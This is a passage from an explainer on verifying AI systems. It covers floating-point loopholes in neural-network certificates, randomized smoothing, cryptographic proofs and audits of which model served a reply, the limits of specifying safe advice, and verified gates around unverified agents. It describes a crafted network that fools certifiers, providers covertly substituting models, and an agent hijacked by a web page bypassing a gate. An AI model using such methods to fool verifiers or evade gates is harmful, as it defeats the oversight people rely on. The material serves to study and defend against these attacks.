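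The same network can therefore give different outputs on different hardware, or even on the same hardware if parallel processors add numbers in a different order. Szász and colleagues used such differences to build networks with hidden behaviour that misled every verifier they tested.

Rounding can also break mathematical properties that hold in exact arithmetic. For example, SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU, never decreases as its input rises in exact arithmetic, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that it can decrease in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. A proof that assumes SoftSign never decreases could therefore fail on a real computer.

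Murray (2026) measured how much this matters in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. The study used a fast method that computes a constant *L*, the most that the gap between the top two scores can change per unit of change in the input. An image is robust to changes of size ε if

gap > *L* × ε

for every competing label. If the gap is 3, *L* is 8 and ε is 0.3, the gap can shrink by at most 2.4, so the label can't change.

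Murray tested a certifier whose own calculations were exact and formally verified. On three normally trained image networks, rounding produced false certificates, but only for input changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. For changes of the usual sizes, a search through ordinary digital images found no false certificates.

An attacker who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray took a network that reads handwritten digits, added a million to each value in its last hidden layer, and changed the output layer to cancel the addition. This has almost no effect in exact arithmetic, but 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits, so adding a million to a small number destroys much of its detail.

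The altered network still classified 98.33% of the digits correctly, down from 98.40%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. The same attack produced false certificates for at least 2.5% of certified images on a clothing dataset and 7.9% on CIFAR-10. A buyer of a network and certificates from an untrusted supplier should therefore ask whether the proof accounts for rounding.

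To fix this, Murray calculates how far rounding could move the output anywhere in the region and requires a gap large enough to cover that as well. This stricter test rejected every certificate that the search had refuted. It rejected few valid ones, except on CIFAR-10. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier used in the experiments is a separate Python program without such a proof.

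Rounding also causes disputes in the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated a question's constraints by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample that existed only because of the tolerance. In 2026, the organisers required every counterexample to lie exactly within the allowed inputs and ran it on a fixed version of standard software. If the output clearly broke the property, the counterexample counted and any tool that had reported a proof lost points. If the output came within 0.0001 of breaking it, the tool that found the counterexample still earned full points, but tools that had reported a proof lost none. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes verdicts reproducible but does not settle borderline cases, which could still have different results on other software.

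### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing runs a network many times on noisy copies of the input instead of analysing the network's units. It therefore works with any network design and scales to larger networks, but its guarantee is statistical and applies to a modified classifier rather than the original network.

In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard version of the guarantee. The modified classifier adds random noise to each number in an image, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and returns the label that the network gives most often. Suppose the network gives the top label with probability at least *p*, where *p* is above one half. If somebody changes the image by a distance *d*, that probability can fall at most to

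Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. The result stays above one half, so the label can't change, as long as

*d* < σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the label stays the same for any change to the input smaller than 0.64. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input numbers, which each range from 0 to 1.

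The method estimates a lower limit on *p* from samples because nobody can compute *p* exactly. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that the estimated limit would be too high. They certified a correct label against any change smaller than 0.5 for 49% of the images they tested from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A change of 0.5 spread evenly over an image's 150,528 numbers moves each one by only about a third of 1/255.

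The guarantee covers an adversary who chooses the worst change within that distance, and the randomness comes only from the method's own noise. Two VNN-COMP tools, NNV and n2v, offer a different statistical method based on conformal prediction, which their developers say also scales better to large networks. But conformal guarantees require new cases to resemble the sampled ones, so they may not hold against an adversary.

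### Certifying language models against word changes

Words can't change gradually as pixels can, so researchers have to decide which changes a proof should cover. One approach is to list acceptable substitutes for each word. If each of 20 words has five possible versions, there are about 95 trillion sentences, too many to test. In 2019, Robin Jia and colleagues covered such combinations by enclosing the numerical representations of each word's substitutes in a box and applying interval arithmetic. Their specially trained models, which were small classifiers rather than chatbots, labelled 75% of film reviews correctly under the worst substitutions an attack could find, compared with 8% for ordinarily trained models.

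The two small safeNLP networks in VNN-COMP classify sentences. One detects users asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other detects medical questions. An existing language model turns a sentence and several rewritten versions of it into points with 30 coordinates. A verifier then checks whether the network gives the right label everywhere in the smallest box that contains those points. The verifier α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 61% of the boxes.

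Many of these counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence, because a box contains points between the sentences that define it. A proof covers only the small network of about 4,000 parameters, not the language model that produces the 30 numbers. A new paraphrase could also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to certify two whole language models, BERT-tiny (4.4 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million). For GPT-2, it checks whether the most likely next token stays the same under small changes to the model's numerical input. The bounds include a safety multiplier, which the paper tested by sampling and attacking the models. At a multiplier of 1.5, some certificates were wrong. At 2, the tests found no errors in 450 cases, but the share of cases it could certify fell from 54% to 40% at one size of change. These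 tests do not prove that the bounds hold, because undiscovered counterexamples could remain. The changes are also very small, and the region around one word's numerical representation may contain no other word.

Even GPT-2 is small by current standards. Command R+, the 2024 model that Wallat and colleagues used in their planting test, has 104 billion parameters, about 840 times as many as GPT-2 and more than a million times as many as the vision transformers in VNN-COMP. The fast method that Murray studied has scaled to models with billions of parameters, but it certifies only that a classifier's label stays the same under small changes to the input. A chatbot's user would want a proof that the answer is right, which would require a specification of what counts as a right answer, and nobody has written one.

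### Compact proofs from interpretability

Another approach is to work out how a network does its task and use that understanding to shorten a proof. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues tested this on small transformers trained to find the largest number in a short list. There are 64⁴, or almost 17 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, so a computer can prove the network's exact accuracy by trying them all. Checking every input is infeasible for GPT-2, whose vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 4 × 10³⁷ sequences of only eight tokens.

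The small transformers find the largest number in a list by paying most attention to it and copying it to the output. A proof can check these two mechanisms separately, for example by comparing numbers in pairs, instead of running the model on every list. This takes far less computation and guarantees a minimum accuracy, but that minimum is usually below the true accuracy.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs needed a better understanding of the network, and a more accurate account of the mechanism gave a tighter guarantee. The main obstacle was the small effects in the network's behaviour that the explanation left out. A proof has to assume the worst about each one, and together they can make the guaranteed accuracy too low to be useful. Larger networks have many more components in which such effects can build up.

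## Proof of which model produced an output

A benchmark score or a verified property applies to a network with particular weights. Someone who uses a model through a company's website or API (an interface for requests from other software) sees only the returned text and can't tell which weights produced it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists substitutes a provider might run for the advertised model: a smaller model from the same family, a version stored with fewer bits, a fine-tuned variant or a different model altogether. Similarly, the model that auditors tested may not be the one the public gets.

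An output's text is poor evidence of which model produced it. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a provider that sends only a small share of requests to a cheaper model, so most answers still come from the advertised one. An honest provider can also look dishonest, because its choices of temperature, default instructions and serving software affect the text and are usually undocumented. Stronger evidence has to come from the computation, through a cryptographic proof, a signed statement from the hardware or a rerun by an auditor.

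### How a cryptographic proof of inference works

Inference means running a trained model to get an output. Before a provider can prove anything about it, the provider publishes a commitment, a short string computed from all the weights. Finding other weights that give the same string is practically impossible. The provider then does the following for each request:

1. It runs a version of the model that uses only whole numbers and records the intermediate values.
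2. It commits to those values in the same way as the weights.
3. It expresses every step of the run as equations and limits that the values must satisfy.
4. It uses random checks to show that they all hold, and sends the result as a proof.

Suppose one step divides 26 by 8 and rounds down to 3. The equation is 26 = 8 × 3 + 2, and the remainder must lie between 0 and 7. Without that limit, a cheating provider could claim the result was 4, because 26 = 8 × 4 − 6.

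A large model produces billions of these equations, but the person checking the proof doesn't have to check each one. An equation's error is 0 if the equation holds. The provider has to multiply each error by a random number and prove that the results add up to zero. If even one equation fails, the sum will almost certainly not be zero. For a billion equations, a procedure called sumcheck takes about 30 rounds to reduce the claim about the whole sum to a claim about one random point. The random numbers come from a hash of the provider's earlier messages, so anyone can check the finished proof without contacting the provider.

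*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system of this kind whose proofs cover the prompt, the whole answer and the model's stopping rule, so a provider can't cut an answer short. The user also supplies a random number that fixes how the model samples its tokens. Under standard assumptions about hash functions, a cheating provider has about a 2⁻¹⁰³ chance of succeeding with each attempt.

Users don't have to trust the provider, but they do have to get the commitment from a reliable source. For an open model, anyone can recompute the commitment from the published weights. Users also need the full input, including any instructions the provider added, because the proof only shows that the model produced the output from that exact input.

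A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of what it proves. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would be enough to recover every weight in the model. A company that needs to keep its weights secret therefore couldn't use the system as it stands.

### The cost of proving a large model

zkLLM, a 2024 system, took around 15 minutes to prove one inference by a language model with up to 13 billion parameters. As recently as March 2026, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, put the usual overhead of such proofs at 1,000 times or more and judged them still infeasible for large models.

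That judgment was soon outdated. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype. It proves inference for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and is the largest model in any of these reports. The table compares FlashProve with Sable, using figures from Solberg and from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

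| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Parameters used for each token | about 17 billion | 32 billion |
| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving time on one graphics processor | about 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Compared with ordinary inference | 72 to 94 times | about 90 times |
| Proof size | 19 MB | 141 MB |
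| Time to check on one processor core | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Covers random sampling | No | Yes |

FlashProve averages nine seconds per request, but it proves requests in batches of 24, so a whole batch takes nearly four minutes at that rate. Sable's proof takes 92.5 seconds and costs about six cents at public rental prices. Ordinary software does the same work in about one second.

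Other systems are slower or harder to assess. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model. The company Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model but hasn't published its code.

Both FlashProve and Sable require the provider to serve the whole-number version of the model, which differs slightly from the original. Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The effect on test scores can be much smaller. For two newer Qwen models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard benchmarks.

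Small differences accumulate over a long reply. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way matched the top choice of FlashProve's whole-number model at every token. FlashProve's default proof checks only one generated token per request. An optional setting checks the whole reply at about the same speed, but it accepts tokens that weren't the model's top choice.

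In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to prove which model produced an ordinary reply, generated with random sampling and unmodified serving software. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds. Song is a single independent researcher and ran only partial tests on larger models, so it is too early to consider the problem solved.

The proving software can also have bugs. Anthropic's team used Lean to prove that FlashProve's protocol is secure, but according to Help Net Security, the company doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

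### Hardware attestation

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that keeps a program's memory encrypted, so that the machine's operating system can't read or alter it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how the processor can identify the software it runs by measuring what is loaded at launch and signing the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Checking a language model requires signed measurements from both the main processor and the graphics processor. The user compares them with the measurements published for the approved software.

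The measurement covers the software, but a provider would normally load the weights afterwards as data. The approved software therefore has to check the weights against a published hash before using them. It also has to sign each answer with a key that never leaves the protected area. Otherwise the attestation would show only that an approved program was running somewhere.

Users have to trust the manufacturer, its signing keys, whoever reviewed the software and whoever has physical access to the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that designers built these environments to resist attacks by software and accepted weaker physical protection in return for speed. This is a problem when the provider is the suspect, because the machine may be in the provider's own building.

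Attestation adds far less overhead than a cryptographic proof, which has an overhead of 70 times or more. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a throughput loss of 4% to 8% on Nvidia's H100, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. But *EnclaveX* (2026) measured an overhead of 35% to 63% in tokens per second for a Llama model with eight billion parameters on the newer H200. *Crypto x AI* cites less than 7% for a Llama model of that size, so the gap probably comes from the serving setup.

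### Recomputation and honest disagreements

In a recomputation audit, the auditor takes a sample of requests and answers, reruns the requests on the advertised model with the same settings, and compares the results. This requires the model's weights and suitable hardware. Users of a closed model have neither, so they must trust the auditor.

An auditor can detect partial substitution by checking a modest random sample of requests. If a provider sends 2% of requests to another model, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of including at least one substituted request. This works only if the provider can't tell which requests the auditor will check, because it could run the advertised model for those alone. Drawing the sample after the provider has answered is safer.

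The main difficulty with checking an output by rerunning the model is that the results often differ even when the provider used the model it claimed. Rounding errors depend on the order in which numbers are added, which varies with the chip and with how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and every later token is then based on different preceding text.

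*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a study of the same models run in 12 hardware and software configurations. Even though the models always output their most probable token, their accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% across configurations. On almost every problem, the reasoning models' outputs diverged within about the first 100 tokens.

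Engineers can fix the order of the additions, as Thinking Machines Lab did in 2025. This made matrix multiplication about 20% slower, and the results still depend on the type of chip. *DiFR* (2025) concludes that auditors can demand an exact match when the model, software and hardware are all the same, but will probably need statistical tests otherwise.

In one such test, the auditor feeds the provider's answer into the advertised model and computes how probable each token is. Both runs then follow the same text, so an early difference can't make the later text diverge. The auditor can also process all the tokens at once, which is faster than generating them one by one.

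In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025), the provider records small fingerprints of the model's internal values, and an auditor recomputes them and compares the two sets, allowing for small differences. *TOPLOC* reports no errors in its own tests, which covered changed models, prompts and numerical precision on several kinds of hardware. These results are strong, but they don't rule out a provider designing a substitute to pass the check.

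Any statistical test may pass a slightly compressed model if its tolerance is loose, but a strict tolerance flags honest providers. If 1% of honest answers fail, 100 checks of an honest provider will produce one false alarm on average, so a single mismatch shouldn't count as proof of cheating.

Anchuri and colleagues propose a check that requires less computation. The provider commits to the model's internal values, and the checker picks one output value at random and recomputes it from the values that feed into it. The checker then picks one of those values and repeats the step until it reaches the input. Anchuri and colleagues check a whole path because checking single random values missed cheating in their tests. The cheating tended to show up only in the late layers. Producing the evidence takes milliseconds. The check can detect a model that behaves very differently, but a lightly compressed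 copy might pass.

Two providers can also check each other if at least one is honest. If their answers differ, they compare their computations at the midpoint, then at the midpoint of the half containing the first disagreement, and so on. For a computation of a billion steps, this takes about 30 comparisons, after which a referee reruns only the single step where they first disagree. *EigenAI* (2026) warns that rerunning settles disputes only if honest runs match to the last bit, since otherwise nobody could tell dishonesty from rounding differences.

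### Content credentials and watermarks

Other techniques attach information about origin to the output itself. Content credentials are signed records, stored with an image, video or document, that list who or what created it and any later edits. A watermark is a hidden signal in the content, such as a slight statistical preference for certain words. Anchuri and colleagues point out that a watermark shows that some AI model was used, not that a specific model ran correctly. A screenshot doesn't keep the original file's credentials, and rewording a text can erase its watermark. Many tools add neither, so a file that lacks both wasn't necessarily made by a person.

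### Carrying an audited score over to the model in use

A proof that a model ran covers only the steps the model took. Unlike a mathematical proof of the answer, it doesn't show that the answer is true. If the council's model learned the deck's capacity from an outdated table, the provider can prove that the model did every multiplication correctly, but the figure will still be wrong.

The proof can, however, link an answer to the model's test results. Suppose an auditor tests a model on 1,000 engineering questions, finds 900 correct answers and publishes the score with the commitment to the model's weights. If the council's answer comes with a valid proof for the same commitment, the council knows that the 90% score belongs to the model that answered. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a meeting about AI verification, describes this use as technically feasible and commercially useful, because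 it would show whether outside evaluations still apply to the model in use.

Unless the weights are public, the auditor needs proofs during the test as well. Without them, the provider could answer the test questions with a better model and publish the commitment for a worse one. The auditor also has to test the whole-number version that the provider will serve, with the same added instructions, sampling settings and search tools. Even then, 90% is an average over the auditor's questions, and it may not apply if the council's questions are harder.

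A provider may not need to prove every answer. If random checks establish that it substitutes another model for at most 5% of requests, substitution can lower accuracy by at most five percentage points, even if every substituted answer is wrong. The service would still answer at least 85% of questions like the auditor's correctly.

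## Why general-purpose models resist verification

The strongest guarantees described so far cover theorems, sorting programs, small networks and records of which model ran. None of them shows that a chatbot's advice is good, which is the assurance people most want. Faster computers or better methods could reduce some of the obstacles, but others are matters of principle and would remain regardless of the resources available.

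### Writing a specification for medical advice

A developer who wants to prove that a chatbot gives helpful medical advice might start with a rule that no reply may harm a patient. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* discusses nearly the same rule and explains why it is hard to formalise. Whether advice harms a patient depends on many facts about the patient and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases of harm. The developer could instead require that the model never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read the model's beliefs.

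The rule is also too weak, because a chatbot that refuses every question never gives harmful advice. The developer might add that replies must follow published treatment guidelines. A machine could check this if somebody translated the guidelines into logic, but a patient with two illnesses may fall under conflicting guidelines. Patients' ratings would be easier to measure, but a model that maximises ratings may learn to recommend antibiotics to patients who ask for them, whether or not the drugs would help.

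Narrow rules work much better. "Never recommend more than 4 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours" is precise enough for a program to check, though the program still has to calculate that two 500-milligram tablets every three hours come to 8 grams a day. The limit also doesn't suit every patient, since 4 grams can be too much for someone who is very light or has liver disease.

More effort can only partly solve this problem. Developers can write additional narrow rules, but there is no single correct definition of "helpful", because what helps a patient depends on what that patient values. A proof also cannot show that a formal rule captures what its author meant.

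### More inputs than anyone can check

People can ask a chatbot almost anything. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, as the Lean theorem about even numbers does for pairs of them, but that proof relies on a simple definition that applies to every even number. Nobody has found a comparably simple description of how a large language model responds to every prompt.

Every model has a limit on how much text it can take, so the number of possible inputs is finite. A computer could check them all in principle, but even GPT-2 has far too many to check in practice. A better understanding of networks could reduce the computation needed. For now, even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools, as Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

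Testing can cover only a sample of inputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that testing a model only through its inputs and outputs can't reliably estimate its risk if the tests rarely include the situations in which it behaves badly.

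### Claims about the world

A verifier could prove that a footbridge deck holds 180 kilonewtons if its steel has a certain strength and thickness, but somebody has to measure the steel to establish that it does.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures caused by software bugs, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

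Better models of the world can cost an enormous amount. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, which Dickson describes as perhaps the most advanced simulation of its kind at the time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Predictive accuracy also may not be enough to make a model safe. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the field, Yu (2026) warns that errors in a system's observations or memory can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model updates. More money can improve a world model, but whether the model matches the world has to be checked by observation, because no proof can settle that even in principle.

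### Agents and changing systems

An AI agent uses tools to act on systems that other people and programs also change, so a fact it has checked can become false before it acts. Suppose a council's agent confirms at 9:00 that the neighbouring crossing will be open on 9 June, and at 9:10 books a footbridge closure for that day. If another department books a closure of the crossing for the same day at 9:05, residents will have no way over the river, even though the agent's check was correct at 9:00.

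Within its own software, the council can solve this by repeating the check when it makes the booking and locking both records until the booking is complete. It has no such control over the weather or residents' behaviour. People may also change their behaviour because of the AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that a self-driving car's safety record could stop being a reliable guide to its future safety if other drivers became more aggressive around such cars. Shifting conditions undermine conformal guarantees in the same way.

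*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that keep learning a model of their surroundings and build a symbolic version of that model for a verifier to analyse. The paper cites encouraging results for individual parts of this design but presents the full design as a vision for future research.

### How small error rates add up

If a report contains 100 independent claims and each has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is

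0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37%. For 300 claims it is about 5%. To have a 95% chance that all 100 claims are right, each claim would need to be about 99.95% reliable.

The calculation holds only if the errors are independent. If all the errors came from the same outdated table, they could occur together, and as many as 99% of such reports might contain no errors. If the errors never occurred together, every report could contain exactly one. Both cases average one false claim per report, so a reader who can tolerate an occasional mistake may not care about the difference. The distribution of errors matters much more in a chain of reasoning, where one false step can ruin the conclusion.

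Small error rates in a world model compound over many steps. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a simple example in which the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A plan that a verifier has proved safe for *n* steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only 37%.

Checks between steps can limit compounding, so the problem is mostly the resources that checking requires. If a checker led the writer to correct 80% of the false claims without introducing new ones, the chance that all 100 claims were right would rise from 37% to 82%. Formal proofs avoid the problem almost entirely. If each line of the 17-million-line Riemann proof had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the proof would contain about 17 errors on average, but Lean's kernel would have caught them.

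### The time people need for checking

In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan for a UK research programme, Nora Ammann writes that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to produce in months, and that the ability to verify it hasn't kept pace. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job estimated to take human engineers two to 17 weeks. The plan gives no measurement of how long people take to review such code, so it doesn't establish how serious the bottleneck is.

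Arithmetic makes the concern plausible. A person who reviewed 200 lines an hour would need 80 hours for the toolkit, and one who spent five minutes on each claim in a 300-claim report would need 25 hours. Machine-checked proofs can reduce this work because people no longer have to read every line of code. They still have to read the specification and the assumptions, which Ammann says need careful human auditing. Proofs therefore save a lot of time for a sorting program, whose specification is two lines long, but would save little for medical advice if the specification were longer than the advice.

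### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some people argue that verifying advanced AI is mathematically impossible, often citing Rice's theorem (1953). According to the theorem, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which relies on the halting problem. Suppose somebody had a perfect detector for programs that ever give dangerous medical advice. Take any program *P* and any input *w*, and write a new program that does the following whatever the user asks:

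1. It runs *P* on *w* and shows the user nothing.
2. If *P* stops, it recommends a lethal dose.

The new program gives dangerous advice if and only if *P* stops on *w*. The detector could therefore decide whether any given program stops on a given input, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

This rules out a universal program checker, but people can still prove things about particular programs, as they often do in Lean. It also allows a checker that sometimes returns "unknown", as a neural-network verifier in effect does when it runs out of time. The theorem doesn't apply to a language model with fixed weights, a limited input and a maximum reply length. Such a model always stops and has finitely many inputs, so the difficulty is the amount of computation needed to check it. An agent that can write and run its own programs with unlimited memory would be closer to the theorem's setting.

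Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that, by Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy a chosen standard. They also argue that developers could build provably aligned systems by combining operations already proved aligned. This would avoid the limit set by Rice's theorem, but somebody would still have to define the standard. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes an earlier paper's use of the theorem and concludes that deciding whether any given machine is moral or contained isn't necessarily impossible. Rice's theorem is therefore a poor reason to give up on verifying a particular AI system, and a much better reason is that nobody has specified the standard it should meet.

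### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a way to get guarantees without understanding the network itself. The AI system proposes a plan and carries it out only if a verifier, using a world model, can establish that the outcome would meet a safety specification, or that the chance of a violation is below a set limit. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already argued for a similar approach, in which even an inscrutable AI system would have to supply a safety proof for each action it recommended.

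The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can interpret to models that experts have fully audited or derived from the laws of physics. Verifiers range from informal testing to a proven limit on the probability of failure. The paper acknowledges that strong guarantees need a verifier near the top of this scale, and that such guarantees take a lot of work even for ordinary software. It predicts that AI will do much of that work.

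The paper uses bridges to show what theory can achieve. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but once engineers understood bridges better, the rate fell to less than 0.4% per decade. But better materials and inspections probably contributed too, and a bridge is far easier to model than a patient.

### Objections and replies

Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to symbols, and a model of the physical world is always an approximation. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that an approximate model can still support a sound guarantee. The model doesn't have to predict a machine's exact temperature if it correctly predicts that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Software can also monitor the machine and switch to a cautious backup if the readings depart from the model.

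This is a good answer where engineers can justify the limit of 50 degrees, but they need evidence about the machine to do so. Hatfield-Dodds therefore says that the proposal has only "moved [the problem] around a bit", and would rather people spent the time studying specific threats. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds adds that monitoring would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. That goes too far, because the guarantee holds only while the world model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is. But the objection does suggest that the term "guaranteed safe" overstates what the method can deliver.

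The two sides also disagree about machines that make DNA. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires simulating entire human bodies for years. Ammann proposes a narrower test of whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, which would require modeling only a tiny patch of the cell's surface. The test would wrongly block some useful gene therapies, and Ammann admits it is beyond current capabilities. It also doesn't obviously cover another danger Dickson mentions, using gene editing to put harmful DNA directly into a cell.

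In another comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro proposes a version that requires much less knowledge of biology. A safety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make any others. This is far more practical, but the safety of the sequences would depend entirely on the board's judgment.

Dickson also predicted that AI would help with proofs long before it helped much with world models and specifications. The Riemann proof fits this prediction, because Claude worked from a formal statement that people had already written. For the same reason, the proof is little evidence about whether AI can write a good model of a hospital.

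Advocates and critics largely agree that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots. Ammann thinks natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety, and recommends the approach instead for software, electrical grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about narrow, well-understood systems when asked whether the approach is feasible, but about AI in general when asked why it matters. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together protect much infrastructure. That is reasonable, but it depends on successful demonstrations, and when Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware", another commenter could reply only that it was too early to expect demonstrations.

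### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, is putting £59 million into such demonstrations through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and will end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that an AI "gatekeeper" could let powerful models run systems such as energy networks under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

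ARIA has since cancelled its plan to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary frontier models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the plan's £18 million to an open-source toolkit for writing and checking formal models. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

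By early December 2026, the programme's applied work had moved mainly to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove the security of production software and hardware. These include code that runs on millions of Android devices, as well as systems that contain AI agents. Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*, puts awards at £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. Each team must state which attacks its proofs cover, and a separate group will try to break what the team builds.

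ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, so they don't show that the original plan was unworkable, but they move the programme into a field where specifications are easier to write. The programme has a precedent in HACMS, an earlier US military research programme whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter with a crew. Ammann notes that such proofs have historically required too much work for large systems. The eight projects should show whether AI can change that.

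### Verified gates around unverified models

The common compromise is to leave the general model unverified and verify a small program, or gate, that its output must pass. Omohundro's list of permitted DNA sequences is one example. Another is a type checker, which rejects a program that adds a date to a sum of money. A type checker works equally well on code from a person or a model, but it can't check whether the program uses the right sum of money.

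A gate can also keep a machine in states from which a simple backup controller can still bring it to safety. Suppose an AI controller is driving a delivery robot at 4 metres per second towards a wall 7 metres away. The brakes can slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second, so stopping from speed *v* takes *v*²/4 metres. The AI proposes to travel at 5 metres per second for the next second. The robot would then be 2 metres from the wall and need 6.25 metres to stop. The gate rejects the proposal and lets the backup brake immediately, which stops the robot in 4 metres.

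This protection works however badly the AI behaves, because the gate checks only speed and distance. But it depends on the brakes working as expected. If a wet floor halved their effect, the robot would need 8 metres to stop and would hit the wall.

A permission check for the council's scheduling agent could be just as simple. Let *M* be the council's list of market days and *k* the number of closures already booked this year. The gate books a closure on date *d* only if

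*d* is not in *M*, the neighbouring crossing is open on *d*, and *k* < 10

A programmer could prove in Lean that the gate never makes a booking that breaks these rules according to the council's records. The proof would cover every proposal, even if a malicious web page had taken control of the agent. It would give no protection if the agent had the password to the booking database, because the agent could bypass the gate.

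| What the agent does | What the gate does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes a closure on a listed market day | Refuses | The rule works |
| Proposes a closure on the day of a large funeral | Books it | No rule covers funerals |
| Proposes a closure on a day to which the market has moved | Books it | The list is out of date |
| Proposes nothing, although the deck needs urgent repairs | Nothing | The gate can't make the agent act |
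| Tells residents that the deck can hold 250 kilonewtons | Nothing | The gate controls only bookings |
| Proposes closing a cracked bridge on a market day | Refuses | The rule keeps a dangerous bridge open |

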